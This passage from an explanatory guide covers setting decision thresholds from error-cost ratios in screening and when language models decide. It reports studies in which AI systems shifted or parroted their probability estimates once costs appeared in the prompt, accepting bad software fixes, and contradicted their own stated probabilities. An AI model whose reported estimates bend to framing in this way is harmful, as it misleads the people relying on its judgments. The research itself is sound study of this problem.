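The best threshold can also depend on the people who review the alarms, because patients are affected by both the tool's errors and the reviewers'. How carefully they review may depend on how many alarms they get. Suppose the tool raises 100 flags per 1,000 people at B, and nurses wrongly dismiss 10% of the ill people flagged. At C it raises 196 flags, most of them false, and nurses wrongly dismiss 25% of the ill people flagged. The clinic then finds 36 ill people at B but only 34.5 at C, so lowering the threshold adds work and misses more disease. These dismissal rates are invented, but the clinic can measure its own by following up the people whom nurses send home.

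### Giving the costs to a language model

When a language model judges the cases, the clinic could put the cost ratio in the model's instructions and let it decide. Or the clinic could have the model give only a probability and use ordinary code to apply the threshold. The ratio should affect the decision but not the probability, because a patient's risk doesn't depend on how bad a miss would be.

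Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with AI systems that review proposed changes to software. They took 360 reported problems in software projects, each with one proposed fix that had passed its tests and one that had failed. A miss here means accepting a bad fix, and a false alarm means rejecting a good one. Four systems each gave the probability that a fix would fail and decided whether to accept it. They did this under two versions of the prompt, which were identical except that one treated the two errors as equally bad, while the other treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm and stated the resulting threshold of 9.1%.

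The reported probability moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of this was random, because the systems also gave different answers to identical prompts, but for three of the four the change was clearly larger than the random variation. One system, Mistral, often repeated the number in its instructions. With one kind of evidence, it reported exactly the stated threshold in 37 of 80 cases, and never did so when the prompt omitted it.

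The researchers then calculated the penalty for the decisions on each pair of fixes, counting 10 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. Rejecting both fixes gives a penalty of 1, because one of them is good and rejecting it is a false alarm.

| System | Model decides, costs in prompt | Code decides, probability from the same prompt | Code decides, probability from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
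| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT/Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

When told how heavily each type of error would count, every system did worse than if it had rejected every fix. Applying the threshold in code to the same probabilities helped little, so most of the harm came from the probabilities. Three systems gave lower estimates of failure on average when told that misses would count heavily, which made them more likely to accept a bad fix.

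With probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the loss fell to between 1.00 and 1.13, about the same as rejecting everything. The systems were still of little use at this ratio because they accepted at most 2.25% of the fixes. Kudum and colleagues also built a version that asked for the probability without mentioning costs, corrected it against known outcomes and combined it with a second model's score. This version accepted 58% to 68% of the fixes at equal costs and none at a ratio of 10. Their test set had a failure rate of 50% by design, so the figures don't predict performance on ordinary software projects. The cost and threshold lines in the prompt also changed together, so the experiment can't show which one shifted the probabilities.

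A clinic or company sometimes has to let the model decide, for example when a small model runs on its own computers without other software around it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied six such models, three Gemma and three Qwen, in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public data sets on subjects such as medicine and finance, and first asked each model for a probability without mentioning costs. They then presented each case again with one of five pairs of error costs, in eight wordings that never stated the threshold.

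When asked for a direct answer, the untrained models contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Adding costs also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 points beyond random variation. The researchers then trained the models on examples that kept the original probability and chose the action it implied. Models trained to write out the calculation did best, and the three strongest misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wordings. The trained models were weaker on unfamiliar wordings, where some did worse than untrained models told to reason step by step.

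In a further test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence in half the cases. No decision is justified without both costs, but when answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training for short answers, five of the six models did so in at least 93% of cases. The best arrangement used one trained model to check whether both costs were present and another to decide. For five of the six models, it gave the right response in 88% to 99% of cases.

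This kind of training makes a model's decisions consistent with its probability estimates, but it doesn't make those estimates accurate, because the researchers used each model's own estimates as the target. A model that estimates a 20% risk at 5% would learn to act as if the risk were 5%.

If ordinary code can make the decision, it is better to put the ratio there than in the prompt. The clinic can then change the threshold without changing the prompt, and it can check the probabilities separately against outcomes. If the ratio has to go into a prompt, the clinic should first run the same cases with several ratios and compare how much the probabilities change between ratios with how much they vary between identical runs.

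### What to record and when to ask again

The clinic should record how it chose the threshold, because someone may need to know years later why the tool misses 10 ill people per 1,000. The record should include the individual ratios, each group's share of the decision, the rule that combined them and the threshold itself. It should also include the version of the tool, the base rate, the date of the last calibration check, the errors the clinic expected and, for a language model, the exact prompt. With this record, the clinic can tell whether a later change requires new questions or only a new calculation.

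| What has changed | What the clinic should do |
|---|---|
| The tool's version or calibration | Count the errors again and keep the ratios |
| The base rate | Recalculate the probabilities and keep the ratios |
| The number of follow-up appointments | Check which settings are still possible |
| What happens to flagged people | Ask for new ratios |
| How well treatment works | Ask for new ratios |
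| Who is being screened | Ask the new group |

A change in treatment is one reason to ask again, because it changes how much harm a miss does. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk of a heart attack. If a better drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, and a miss goes from 9 times as bad as a false alarm to 19 times as bad.

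The yearly repeat with a sample of patients can catch other changes in their views, but *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing tangible. The clinic should tell respondents which setting it chose, how their group's answers compared with the others, and what would make it change the setting. Lee and colleagues' system does some of this by showing staff how each group ranked a recommended recipient. Several participants asked to see more, including each group's first choice.
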